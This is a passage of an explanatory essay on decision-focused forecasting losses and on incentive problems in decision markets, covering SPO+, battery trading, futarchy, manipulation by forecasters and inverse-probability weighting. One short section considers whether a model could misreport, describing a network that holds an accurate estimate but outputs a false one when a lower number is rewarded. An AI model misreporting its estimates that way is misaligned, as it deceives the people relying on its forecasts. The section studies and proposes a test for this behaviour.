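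Elmachtoub and Grigas use this to prove that the true mean is the only minimizer of expected SPO+ loss under four conditions: the costs have a probability density above zero everywhere, they are symmetric about their mean, the mean has a single best decision, and there is more than one decision to choose from. Normally distributed errors satisfy the first two. The theorem also assumes that the model can make any forecast for each case, so it does not cover the model that can forecast only w times x. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, a 2021 paper co-written by Grigas, adds bounds on the regret that remains when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum.

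Rain forecasts don't meet the conditions. For the commuter, carrying an umbrella costs 1 on a dry day and saves 2 on a wet one. If the chance of rain is 0.4, carrying has an average net cost of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so she should carry it. Forecasting this true average gives an expected SPO+ loss of 1.48. A false forecast of +0.5 gives the lowest possible expected loss, 1.2, but leads her to make the wrong decision and leave the umbrella at home.

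With two actions, minimizing SPO+ selects the action that is more often the best one, regardless of the stakes. Here 60 per cent of days are dry, so it selects the action that is best on dry days. The minimizing forecast is +0.5 whether the chance of rain is 10 or 40 per cent. When both kinds of error are equally harmful, SPO+ reduces, up to a change of scale, to the hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers. The decisions are then right, but the probabilities still can't be recovered from the forecasts.

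### A battery that trades on price forecasts

*Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) traces a nearly ignored error to its financial cost. The battery in the study buys electricity on the Indian day-ahead market when it is cheap, sells it when it is expensive, and ends each day with the charge it started with. If the battery lost no energy, it would sell as much as it bought. Adding Rs 1,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to every price would then raise its costs and revenues equally and leave the best schedule unchanged.

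The battery in the study returns 85 per cent of the energy it takes in. If every price rises by k, its operator pays k more for each MWh bought and earns 0.85k more from reselling what is left. The rise therefore has the same effect as a fee of 0.15k on each MWh bought, and this is the only way the overall price level affects the schedule. Because the loss changes so little with the price level, the model learns that level poorly in training, a problem statisticians call weak identification.

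Even the forecasts that minimize the SPO+ loss are too high overall. The mirror-image prices contain the forecast error twice, which exaggerates price differences within the day and makes extra trades look profitable. With forecasts from an ordinary regression, the best schedule under these prices charged 5.25 MWh a day, compared with 5.04 under the true prices. Raising all forecast prices acts as a fee that removes the extra trades, and the SPO+ loss is lowest when the forecasts are raised by Rs 573 per MWh. This reduces the loss by only about Rs 18 a day, out of about Rs 5,500. With the squared-error term that Mukherjee and Panda added in training, the forecasts that minimize the loss are too high by only about Rs 34 per MWh.

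Incomplete training did far more damage. With 150 training steps at each refit, the forecasts for the first year were on average Rs 2,449 per MWh too high. With 5,000 steps, the average overestimate fell to Rs 427, and the year's regret fell from Rs 660,000 to Rs 458,000 per megawatt of battery. The market was changing, and the model adapted slowly in a direction where the loss was almost flat. In one run, between July and October 2022, the constant term fell from about 5,900 to 1,200 in the ordinary regression but only from 6,000 to 4,800 in the decision-focused model.

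Much of the harm came from clipping the forecasts after training. Indian regulators cap the price, and an operator may naturally lower any forecast above the cap to the cap, which can only reduce the forecast error. Suppose the true prices in two periods are 5 and 10, the cap is 10, and a round trip costs 4 in fees and wear. A forecast of 7 and 14 has an SPO+ loss of zero. Its price difference is 7, so a lossless battery trades and earns 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. Clipping changes the forecast to 7 and 10, and the battery stays idle because the difference of 3 is less than the round-trip cost. Clipping lowers the mean squared error from 10 to 2 but also lowers the profit from 1 to 0.

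In the first year of the real data, clipping raised the regret of the undertrained SPO+ forecasts from Rs 564,000 to Rs 652,000. Replacing their daily average with the regression's lowered it to Rs 493,000, with or without clipping. Training on the clipped forecasts did not prevent the drift. Once a forecast price is above the cap, moving it slightly does not change the clipped value, so training gets no direct signal to lower the price.

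The main comparison covered 1,158 days, from July 2023 to August 2026. A plain average of three statistical forecasts had an annual regret of Rs 243,000 per megawatt, compared with Rs 290,000 for the best of five decision-focused variants. The gap is only about 0.7 per cent of what the battery would earn with perfect foresight, but its confidence interval excludes zero. The average also beat the best variant in all eight battery designs that Mukherjee and Panda tried. Training all five variants for longer did not change the result, so the early price-level problem cannot explain it.

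This does not show that training on decisions made the forecasts worse, because the average combined three methods, two of which had richer inputs or more flexible forms than the plain regression. A fairer test of the training objective compares that regression with the SPO+ model that used the same inputs. The regression had a regret of Rs 317,000 and the SPO+ model Rs 309,000, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The best decision-focused variant, a neural network that took its price level from the regression, did beat the regression.

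Mukherjee and Panda had also selected the average in earlier work on overlapping data, which gave it some advantage, so they ran another test on 53 days in September and October 2026, when 62 per cent of prices were at the cap. The plain regression did best, no decision-focused variant beat the average, and most differences from the average could have been due to chance. The findings cover only these variants in one market with a price cap, and Mukherjee and Panda note that another 2026 study reports strong results for decision-focused training in energy storage.

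### Adding accuracy back into the loss

A common remedy is to train on a weighted sum of a decision loss and a strictly proper score. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) does this for models that forecast by producing many possible outcomes. It adds the loss from the action that is best under the forecast to the energy score, a strictly proper score for continuous quantities. Lower is better for both. The sum is also strictly proper, because the true distribution minimizes both parts on average and any other forecast does worse on the energy score.

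This guarantee holds only if the model can represent the truth. In the three-day example, minimising a mixture of squared error and the commuter's regret selects w = 1/6 once regret has more than about 12 per cent of the weight. The reports are then 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, the most accurate the model can give while still leading her to the right decisions. The accuracy term breaks the ties, but the model still reports 0.50 where the truth is 0.9.

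Raeth and Ludwig's clearest evidence comes from artificial data, where they know the true distribution. A model trained on the energy score alone gave too little probability to a costly group of outcomes that occurs 40 per cent of the time. Adding the decision loss moved that probability towards 40 per cent, which made the forecasts more accurate as well as more useful. With the decision loss alone, the chosen actions remained good but the forecast distribution degenerated.

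The second test concerns a wind farm that must promise power six hours ahead. Turbines shut down in very strong wind, which happens about 5 per cent of the time, and failing to foresee it is expensive. At times when strong wind did arrive, putting 90 per cent of the weight on the decision loss improved one type of model's energy score by 12 per cent and its costs by 11 per cent. But a model that always forecast gales would also do well at those times. Average costs over all conditions barely changed, both for the wind farm and in a test on frost protection in Berlin, where the energy score got worse as the decision loss was given more weight.

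Raeth and Ludwig also check decision calibration, which requires the loss that a forecast predicts for the chosen action to match the actual loss on average. This check can detect some false forecasts. With w = 0.15, for example, the commuter would expect a loss of 0.9 when x = 2, but the actual average loss would be 0.6. The check cannot detect the false report of 0.45 at x = 3, because the loss from carrying an umbrella is 1 whatever the weather.

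Their measure of calibration is also open to question. It averages the absolute gap between predicted and actual loss in each case, which can reward a false forecast. If a commuter without an umbrella loses 3 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, and the chance of rain is 0.2, an honest forecast predicts a loss of 0.6 and has an average gap of 0.96. A forecast that gives a zero chance of rain predicts a loss of 0 and has an average gap of only 0.6. The reported improvements on this measure, 22 per cent for strong wind and about 15 per cent for frost, are therefore weak evidence of better calibration.

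### Whether a model can misreport

"Misreporting" is the wrong word for these models' errors. A person who believes the chance of rain is 0.9 and says 0.45 has misreported. The model with w = 0.15 also gives a false forecast of 0.45, but it contains no other estimate. A stronger reward for honesty would not help, because no value of w gives all three probabilities, and even the least-squares version is wrong on all three kinds of day. The battery model's inflated prices were likewise a failure to learn.

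The word "misreporting" fits better when a system has accurate information that its forecast leaves out. A large neural network might estimate the chance of rain quite precisely in its inner layers but output a number that is merely on the correct side of 1/3. Engineers could test for this by freezing the inner layers and fitting a new output layer with the Brier score. If the new forecasts were much more accurate on fresh data, the inner layers already held the information, but the old output layer may never have learned to use it. There would be evidence of something closer to deception if the model reported 0.9 when nothing depended on the answer and 0.45 when a lower number brought a reward.

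The forecast of 0.45 does the painter the same harm whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. A model that is too simple needs more capacity, and one that has not finished learning needs more training or a separate estimate of whatever the loss ignores. If the model already contains the information, retraining its output on a strictly proper score may be enough.

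## When only the chosen action's result is ever seen

A manager who hires one of two candidates never sees how the other would have done, whereas the commuter finds out whether it rained even if she left her umbrella at home, and a routing program can look up travel times on roads its driver avoided. In many decisions, like the manager's, the principal can check only the forecast for the action she took, so a forecaster can gain by misrepresenting an action that nobody takes. If the principal always takes the action that looks best, no payment can make honesty about every action strictly better for the forecaster than every other report.

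### One row for each action

To compare her options, the principal asks for a conditional forecast, which is a set of forecasts, one for each action she might take. Chen and colleagues write it as a table. For the company choosing between solar and wind projects, it might look like this:

| Action | Chance of profit | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 3/5 |

If the company invests in solar, the result tests only the solar row.

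A table with a separate forecast for each action can be correct even when no single forecast can be. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. Any single forecast is then wrong, because a high one leads to few infections and a low one leads to many. The correct table gives many infections without distancing and few with it. The table can be correct because the forecast influences infections only through the officials' action, so the true chances in each row are the same whatever the forecaster reports. They call this condition forecast-invariance. The problems below arise even when it holds.

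### Hanson's cancelled bets

Robin Hanson, the economist who devised market scoring rules, proposed getting such tables from betting markets. In *Policy Markets* (1996), he imagined two markets in bets on whether the United States would go to war. One would cancel all its bets if Bill Clinton lost that year's presidential election, and the other if he won. The odds in the two markets would estimate the chance of war with and without Clinton, and voters could compare them.

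Traders can make the same bets without refunds by swapping assets that pay only in certain circumstances. Suppose one asset pays $1 if Clinton wins and there is a war, and another pays $1 if Clinton wins, whether or not there is a war. If the first costs 6 cents and the second 60, the prices imply a 10 per cent chance of war if Clinton wins. If Clinton loses, both assets are worthless, so it makes no difference which one a trader holds.

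A day later, Hanson, in *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down*, suggested a market in a company's shares that would cancel all trades unless the chief executive left within a year. A price consistently above the ordinary share price would suggest that investors expected the company to do better under someone else. Hanson later called such markets "decision markets" and their use in government "futarchy". According to *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson's essay for the proposal's thirtieth anniversary, few organizations have been willing to try decision markets, though some trials have begun in the last few years.

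When bets on the actions not taken are cancelled, a price estimates the chance of the outcome given that the bet stands, which can differ from the chance if the principal took the action. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses an example from the blogger Dynomight. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that this is heads. Each coin has a market that pays $1 for heads. The organizer flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the other market. If traders will learn the truth about coin B before the organizer chooses, a bet on B is worth almost $1 today, because the organizer will flip B only if it always lands heads. When someone ran this game with real bidders, they priced B far above A.

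In that version the prices are right by the time the organizer chooses. But suppose the organizer is equally likely to choose before or after the news about coin B. If traders expect B to have the higher price until the news arrives, a bet on B is worth 0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 74 cents. An organizer who chooses before the news will then flip B, the slightly worse coin. Hanson's remedy is to prevent new information from arriving between the final prices and the decision. If the decision date is uncertain, the organizer can open a new market just before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

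The traders in this example are honest and better timing solves the problem, but it does not help when a forecaster gains by lying about one of the actions.

### Steering the principal towards predictable actions

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this kind of manipulation formally in 2010. In Boeken and colleagues' version of their example, the principal takes whichever of two actions, A or B, has the higher reported chance of success. The forecaster believes the chances are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, and receives the Brier score for the action taken.

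| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | True chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | A | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | B | 0.25 | −0.19 |

The forecaster is not penalized for understating A's chance, because the principal then takes B and never tests the report on A. Any report for A below 0.25 would work as well as 0.2. The forecaster gains about 0.06, and the principal's chance of success falls by half.

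The gain comes from the Brier score's reward for predictability, which affects the report here because the report selects the event.

Under the Brier score, the forecaster prefers the action whose chance of success is further from one half, which is not always the worse action. With two actions, it prefers the worse one exactly when the two chances add up to less than 1. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.5, the better action is also the more predictable, and an honest report is optimal. The incentive to mislead can be large when every option is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a research funder must choose between a project with a 30 per cent chance of success and one with a 1 per cent chance. An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.21. A forecaster who puts the better project's chance at zero, so that the funder picks the other one, expects about −0.01.

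Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, calls this a fundamental conflict of interest because it prevents the principal from simply taking the action she prefers. Boeken and colleagues give an example from traffic forecasting. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a severe jam there, which sends all the drivers to the more predictable Route B. The forecaster then earns a good score for accurately predicting traffic on Route B, and nobody finds out that Route A would have been clear.

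### Steering the principal towards errors worth correcting

In a decision market, as in Hanson's other markets, the reward for predictability cancels out. But traders can profit only by improving the forecast for the action the principal takes, which gives them a different reason to mislead her.

Chen and colleagues show this with the solar and wind investments. Suppose the market's current forecast, shown in the table above, is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader before the market closes agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will invest in whichever project has the higher chance of profit in the final forecast.

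If the trader corrects the solar forecast and leaves the wind forecast alone, the company invests in wind and the market cancels the bets on solar, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader also reports that wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for having corrected the solar forecast. The score here is twice the Brier score plus 1, so the expected profit is twice the squared distance between 2/3 and 1/3. The false wind report leaves the company with a 1/3 chance of making a profit, instead of the 2/5 chance it would have had with wind.

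The trader's information about solar is useful to the company because it changes the decision, but that change is also why an honest trader earns nothing from it. This also weakens the incentive to do research, because a trader who pays to investigate the market's favourite project and finds it worse than the alternative cannot recover the cost by reporting honestly.

The lie is risky for anyone who does not trade last. If another trader moves the wind forecast back to 2/5, the company invests in wind, and the trader who reported zero expects to lose 0.32. Another trader with the same beliefs would expect to gain 0.32 by making that correction. Other traders therefore have a reason to correct a lie, but they cannot do so if it is made just before the market closes.

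The two motives can conflict. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, imagine a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance. A trader believes the true chances are 70 and 80 per cent. Developer B is the better hire and the more predictable, so a single forecaster with these beliefs, paid by the Brier score, would have no reason to mislead the manager. The trader, however, agrees with the market about B and can profit only by correcting the forecast for A. By reporting 70 per cent for A and a lower figure for B, the trader gets A hired and expects a profit of 0.01 under the Brier score.

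### Why the false forecast stays hidden

In all these cases, the false forecast prevents the test that would have exposed it, so checking the forecaster's record does not help. Suppose the forecaster who believes 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B repeats the manipulation over a thousand similar decisions. The principal takes action B every time, and it succeeds about 250 times. The forecasts of 0.25 look well calibrated, and the average score is better than an honest forecaster would have earned. The principal doesn't know how often A succeeds, because she has never tried it. To discover the lie, she would have to take A occasionally or get evidence from someone who had.

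Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways in which a table can be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right about every action the principal might take after reading it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about all the other actions. The manipulated table, with 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, is observationally correct but counterfactually false. The forecaster's report determines which row the principal observes, and an honest report would have led the principal to test the forecast for A.

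In this example, the Brier score ensures observational correctness. The forecaster does best to accurately report the chance for whichever action it wants the principal to take, and to understate the other action's chance if necessary. The principal can therefore rely on the forecast for the action she takes, but she may still take the wrong action.

### Why no payment can fix the whole table

Even a payment that depends in any way on the whole reported table, the action taken and its result cannot always make honesty the only best report. Suppose Ruth believes that actions A and B have success chances of 0.5 and 0.25, while Omar believes that they are 0.5 and 0.1. The principal takes A whether she receives Ruth's table or Omar's. Because Ruth and Omar agree about A, they also agree on the expected payment for submitting each table. Honesty is Ruth's only best report only if her table has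 a higher expected payment than Omar's, and it is Omar's only best report only if his table has a higher expected payment than hers. No payment can meet both requirements, since they agree on what each table's expected payment is.

The same argument covers every deterministic decision rule, meaning any rule that always turns the same table into the same action. It needs only two different tables that lead to the same action and have the same row for that action. Such a pair always exists. With two actions and only the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 allowed, there are nine possible tables. If there were no such pair, at most three tables could lead to A, one for each possible value in A's row, and at most three to B. But the rule must choose an action for all nine. With more actions, the number of tables grows faster than the number this restriction allows.

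Othman and Sandholm proved the result for deterministic rules and a single forecaster. In the 2011 paper, Chen and colleagues extended it to decision markets, and to any rule that sometimes gives an action no chance, even if it chooses randomly among the others. With a single forecaster, a rule can still exclude an action after certain tables, but these exceptions are minor. Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that arbitrarily close to any such table there is another after which every action must have some chance.

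*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarizes another result from Othman and Sandholm, about rules that violate the "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Under such a rule, the forecast for a third action can change the principal's choice between two others. The forecaster can then report honestly on those two and misreport the third, so that the principal chooses whichever of the two gives the forecaster the better score.

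Bonuses based on the untested forecasts do not help either. Boeken and colleagues show that when the principal maximizes her expected utility, honesty remains optimal only if the forecasts for untaken actions affect the payment solely through her choice of action. A suitable payment can still lead her to the best action and elicit an honest forecast for it, as long as she does not also require a strict incentive for honesty about the other actions.

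### When even the tested forecast is false

Boeken and colleagues also prove that a forecaster's best report can include a false forecast for the action taken. Their theorem concerns ordinary scores, which depend only on the forecast for the action taken and on its result. It assumes forecast-invariance and requires the same score to work for every deterministic decision rule the principal might use. A second version covers rules that always give every action some chance.

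The theorem also applies only if some false forecast of an easy event has a lower expected score than an honest forecast of that event, but a higher one than an honest forecast of a hard event. The Brier score meets this condition. If an event has a 0.9 chance, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of −0.10, which lies between −0.09 for an honest forecast and −0.25 for an honest forecast of a coin toss. The logarithmic score also meets the condition, but a flat payment does not, because all forecasts earn the same.

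Under these conditions, no ordinary score is guaranteed to make an observationally correct report optimal. The proof uses a decision rule that penalizes accuracy. Suppose action A has a 0.9 chance of success and action B has a 0.5 chance. The principal takes A if the forecast for A is exactly 0.8, and otherwise takes B. An honest forecaster has an expected score of −0.25, because the principal takes B. A forecaster who reports 0.8 for A has an expected score of −0.10. A long record could expose this misreport, because the principal takes A and would see it succeed 90 per cent of the time after forecasts of 80 per cent.

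A rule that depends on a forecast of exactly 0.8 is unrealistic, but more plausible rules have the same effect. Suppose the principal normally takes the action with the higher forecast, but ignores any action whose forecast is above 0.85 because that seems too good to be true. A forecaster who believes that A has a 0.9 chance does best by reporting 0.85. Its expected score is then about −0.09, compared with −0.25 for an honest report.

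Randomizing the choice does not solve this problem by itself. Suppose the principal takes A with probability 3/4 if the forecast for A is 0.8, and with probability 1/4 otherwise. Either action can now be taken whatever the forecast, but the honest forecaster expects a score of −0.21, while the forecaster who reports 0.8 expects about −0.14. The report still influences which action is likely to be taken and scored. To correct for that influence, the principal must also adjust the score for the probability of the action she took, and ordinary scores don't include this adjustment.

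## Randomizing the choice and reweighting the score

A principal who takes only one action can still reward honesty about all of them, but she has to choose partly at random, with some chance of taking each action, and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action she took. Chen and colleagues compare her to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one randomly drawn exam question per student. If some questions are more likely to be drawn than others, students will work on those and neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by dividing each mark by the probability of drawing that question, so that a question with a 10 per cent chance counts tenfold when it is drawn. On average, students then get the same total as if the assistant had marked the whole exam.

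### The full-support theorem

A decision rule is the principal's method for turning forecasts into an action, or into probabilities of actions. It has full support if it gives every action a probability above zero, whatever the forecasts. In 2011, Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can be strictly proper if and only if its decision rule has full support. They assume that traders care only about the expected profit on their current forecast.

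Full support is necessary, as the example of Ruth and Omar showed. If a company might choose solar or hydro after the final forecast but has no chance of choosing wind, it never tests the wind row. Two traders who disagree only about wind then have the same best reports under any payment.

To see why full support is enough, let d(a) be the probability that the principal takes action a, and let s be any strictly proper score, such as the Brier score. The principal pays s/d(a) for the forecast about the action she took. The expected payment is

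Σ d(a) × (expected s for action a) / d(a) = Σ (expected s for action a)

where both sums run over all the actions. The probabilities cancel. The forecaster expects what it would get if the principal could take every action and pay the ordinary score for each, so it does best to report every row honestly. This repair is called inverse-probability weighting.

The repair works only with both parts. Suppose the forecaster believes that actions A and B have success chances of 0.5 and 0.25, and the principal now has a 0.9 probability of taking the action with the higher report.

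| Report for A | Report for B | Probability of taking A | Expected Brier score | Expected weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.244 | −0.4375 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.203 | −0.5275 |

Without weighting, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.9 × (−0.25) + 0.1 × (−0.1875), or −0.244. If it reports 0.2 for A instead, the principal will probably choose B. The forecaster then expects −0.34 in the rare case when the principal chooses A and tests the false forecast, but its overall expected score rises to −0.203.

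Randomizing without weighting can make the problem worse. When the principal always took the action with the higher report, the forecaster had a reason to be accurate about that action. With randomization, its best strategy is to report about 0.275 for both actions, with B slightly higher, for an expected score of −0.199, so the forecast for B is now false too. In this example, the plain Brier score rewards a false report whenever the principal takes the action with the higher report more than about 62 per cent of the time.

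With weighting, the honest report earns −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375, and the false one earns −0.34 − 0.1875 = −0.5275. The difference of 0.09 is the squared distance between 0.5 and 0.2, the same as if the principal were certain to test A.

### How weighting works in a market

In a decision market, the principal divides each trader's profit or loss by the probability of the action she takes, using the probabilities she sets after the final forecast. The last trader in the solar and wind market agreed with the market about wind but thought solar's chance of profit was 1/3 instead of 2/3. When the company always chose the favourite, this trader expected to earn nothing from an honest report and could gain by also claiming that wind had no chance. If the company instead gives both options a positive probability of being chosen and weights the scores, the trader expects a profit of 2/9 from correcting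 the solar forecast, even if the correction makes wind the favourite. Adding the lie about wind would lower that by 0.32, resulting in an expected loss.

Because the probabilities cancel, traders do not need to know them in advance. They only need to trust that every action will have some chance of being chosen. The company can therefore wait for the final forecast before setting the probabilities.

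To a risk-neutral trader, such a market is equivalent to a set of separate prediction markets, one for each action. According to Chen and colleagues, results about how well prediction markets pool traders' information carry over if what traders know about one action is unrelated to what they know about the others. In 2014 they left open the case where the same information bears on several actions, as a forecast of electricity demand would bear on both solar and wind.

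Dividing an ordinary score by the probability is only one possible payment. The general formula uses a strictly convex function G, as ordinary scoring rules do, but G now depends on the whole reported table, r:

payment = G(r) − G′(r)·r + G′(a, y)/d(a)

G′(r) is the list of slopes of G at r, one for each cell of the table. The dot means multiplying each slope by the reported probability in its cell and adding the results. G′(a, y) is the slope for the cell with the action taken and the outcome observed. If the forecaster's belief is the table q, its expected payment is G(r) + G′(r)·(q − r), which is the height at q of the plane that touches G at r. The expected payment is highest when r equals q, for the same reason as before. In 2014, Chen and colleagues proved that every strictly proper payment for a decision market has this form, apart from variants with the same expected profits.

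### A near-exception for a single forecaster

With a single forecaster, the principal can sometimes rule out an action completely. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give an example in which she takes each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. Let the reports for A and B be x and y. The forecaster receives 2(x + y) − x² − y² if the action succeeds and −x² − y² if it fails. With beliefs of 0.5 and 0.25, its expected payment works out as

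2(0.5x + 0.25y) − x² − y²

which is highest at x = 0.5 and y = 0.25. If the forecaster reports zero for B, the principal never takes B. But this lie lowers the expected payment by 0.0625, because the reward for success depends on the sum of the reports. The rule is therefore strictly proper even though it excludes any action with a report of zero.

The exception is narrow, because any report above zero gives the action some chance of being chosen. More generally, a rule can exclude an action only at tables where G is flat in the direction of that action's row. If G is strictly convex and the other rows are fixed, it can be flat in this way at no more than one point. The rule in the example also lowers the principal's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.42, because the principal takes A only two thirds of the time.

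The same rule fails in a market. Suppose the market's forecasts for two actions are 0.8 and 0.7, and a trader agrees with both. Chen and Kash show that this trader's best report is 0.75 for each action, so the principal can't tell which is better. The trader pays the previous forecast's score, which is higher if the chosen action succeeds. Equal reports make the better action less likely to be chosen. This lowers the expected payment by 0.01, while the misreport itself loses the trader only 0.005. Chen and Kash asked whether any randomized rule could give good incentives in a market. Inverse-probability weighting does, because it divides both the new and the old score by the same final probability.

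### What the repair costs

The principal lowers her chance of success by sometimes taking an action that she expects to be worse. If she does this rarely, the loss is small, but the payments become larger and less predictable. The table shows this for an honest forecaster who believes the chances of success are 0.5 and 0.25.

| Probability of taking B | Overall chance of success | Multiplier on B's score | Forecaster's worst score | Chance of the worst score |
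|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 10 | −5.6 | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.4975 | 100 | −56 | 0.25% |
| 0.001 | 0.49975 | 1,000 | −563 | 0.025% |

The expected score is −0.4375 in every row. The score is worst when the principal takes B and it succeeds, even though the forecast of 0.25 was honest and correct.

The solar trader faces a similar gamble. If the company takes the less favoured project with probability 0.1, an honest correction has a 90 per cent chance of earning nothing. Otherwise the trader wins or loses about 6.7, with a win twice as likely as a loss. A risk-neutral trader with enough money would accept this gamble. A more cautious trader might stay out of the market, and the principal would have to make sure that every trader could cover a loss.

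The principal's largest possible loss grows in the same way. If a market scored by the Brier rule opens at 0.5 for each action, she can owe at most 0.25 before weighting, but weighting can raise this to 25 if she takes an action that had a probability of 0.01. Chen and colleagues point out that her possible loss has no limit if the decision rule lets any action's probability come arbitrarily close to zero.

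A fixed budget therefore sets a minimum probability for each action, equal to the most the principal could owe on it before weighting, divided by her budget. The expected total payment does not depend on the probabilities, so a risk-neutral principal should give all the remaining probability to the best action. Suppose the market opens at 0.5 and her budget is 1. If the final forecast for B is 0.25, she could owe up to 0.1875 on B before weighting, so she must take B with a probability of at least 0.1875. If traders become almost certain that B will fail, the minimum rises to nearly 0.25. She therefore has to take a bad action more often when the traders have taught her more about it.

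How much this matters depends on the action. A company can occasionally run the weaker of two advertisements without losing much, but a hospital could not give patients a treatment it expected to harm them just to keep its forecasters honest.

### Whether forecasters will believe the principal

Once the principal has the forecasts, she has a strong incentive to take the best action and skip the random draw. Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager who would have to risk hiring the slower of two developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". They think decision markets will probably need a more credible design before anyone uses them in practice.

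The incentive for honesty depends on what forecasters expect the decision maker to do. Suppose she announces that she will take the less favoured action with probability 0.1 and weights the scores accordingly, but the forecaster thinks the real probability is 0.01. If the forecaster believes the probabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for the other action, it expects a score of −0.294 from reporting honestly and −0.240 from reporting 0.2 for A. Misreporting therefore gives the higher expected score again, even though the announced rule gives every action a positive probability and the weights match the announcement.

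Forecasters cannot tell from a single decision whether she kept her promise, because an honest draw would usually pick her favourite action too. An outside party could make the draw in public, but she would still have to carry out the result. The promise is easier to believe when she makes many small decisions of the same kind, because forecasters can then check how often she takes the less favoured action.

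### Why random choices give causal forecasts

Random choice can also justify treating a conditional forecast as a forecast of the action's effect. Otherwise, the principal may act on information that also bears on the result, so what tends to happen when she takes an action can differ from what would happen if she took it, as with Dynomight's coins. Boeken and colleagues have to rule this out by assuming that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. If the principal bases her probabilities only on the published forecasts and then picks at random according to them, this assumption holds for the same reason as in a randomized medical trial.

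Weighting can help even when the organizer uses private information. Suppose there is a 59 per cent chance that the coin, which always lands the same way, lands heads. The organizer will learn which way it lands before choosing, and will then flip it with probability 0.9 if it lands heads and 0.1 if it lands tails. In a market that refunds bets when the coin is not flipped, a $1 bet on heads is worth about 93 cents, because the organizer is more likely to flip the coin if it lands heads. If there are no refunds, and the bet instead pays $1 divided by the probability the organizer used when the coin is flipped and lands heads, it is worth 0.59 × 0.9/0.9, or 59 cents. This works only if the organizer reports that probability truthfully.

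Occasional random choices also produce a record that can expose lies. If action A has a 0.5 chance of success but the forecaster reports 0.2 in a thousand similar decisions, a principal who takes the less favoured action 10 per cent of the time will try A about a hundred times. It will succeed about fifty times, whereas the reports predict about twenty.

### Decision markets with shares

Most people who trade on forecasts buy and sell shares and never see a scoring rule. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) outlined a decision market that uses shares, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) developed it in full. Each share is tied to an action and an outcome. If the principal takes that action and that outcome follows, the share pays $1 divided by the probability that she would take that action. All other shares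 pay nothing, and traders get no refund for shares in actions she did not take.

If the principal takes B with probability 0.1 and B succeeds a quarter of the time, a share in B's success has a 2.5 per cent chance of paying $10. It is worth 25 cents, so its price in dollars still equals B's chance of success. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that traders have the same expected profit as in the corresponding market with weighted scores, although the distribution of gains and losses differs.

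In their numerical example, a market using the logarithmic score opens at 50 per cent for both actions. A trader buys two shares in the first action's success, which moves that forecast to 88 per cent, and one share in the second action's failure, which moves the forecast of success to 27 per cent. If the principal then takes the second action with probability 0.1, the largest possible losses are:

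| Type of market | Trader's worst loss | Principal's worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | $6.20 | $3.80 |
| Shares | $2.05 | $7.95 |

A trader who buys shares can lose only the purchase price, whatever probabilities the principal sets. This makes the market easier to run, because nobody has to collect debts from traders. But the principal takes on more risk, and no deposit fixed in advance is sure to cover it. In an ordinary prediction market, as traders buy more shares in one outcome, the price of each new share approaches the $1 it might pay, so the money collected covers most of the payout. Here a share still costs less than $1 but could pay $10 or $100.

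Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that the principal could buy insurance. In the example, she would pay an insurer $3 and receive $2.22 if she took the first action or $10 if she took the second, which is a fair bet at those probabilities. Her worst loss would fall to $0.95. A real insurer would charge more and would also want to watch the draw, because an insured principal expects to make money by deliberately taking the second action.

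Evidence on how people behave in these markets is limited. Wang and Pfeiffer cite a laboratory study by Lian Jian and Rahul Sami, which found that share trading and scoring rules performed similarly in ordinary prediction markets. As of 2021, nobody had made the same comparison for decision markets, although experiments on them often used share trading. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) used a decision market to choose which studies to repeat. Random choice suits this setting because repeating a study is informative even when traders expect it to fail.

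### Scoring only the forecaster's error

Boeken and colleagues propose a different fix, which targets the reward for predictability. That reward is the second term of the expected Brier score, −(r − p)² − p(1 − p), where r is the report and p is now the true chance. If the principal could penalize the forecaster only for the first term, the squared error, an accurate forecast would incur no penalty whichever action she took. The squared error is a divergence, a measure of how far a forecast is from the truth.

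The principal does not know p, but she can estimate the squared error without bias if she sees at least two results of the same action. For an action that she tries n times, with a fraction p̂ of successes, the charge is

(p̂ − r)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

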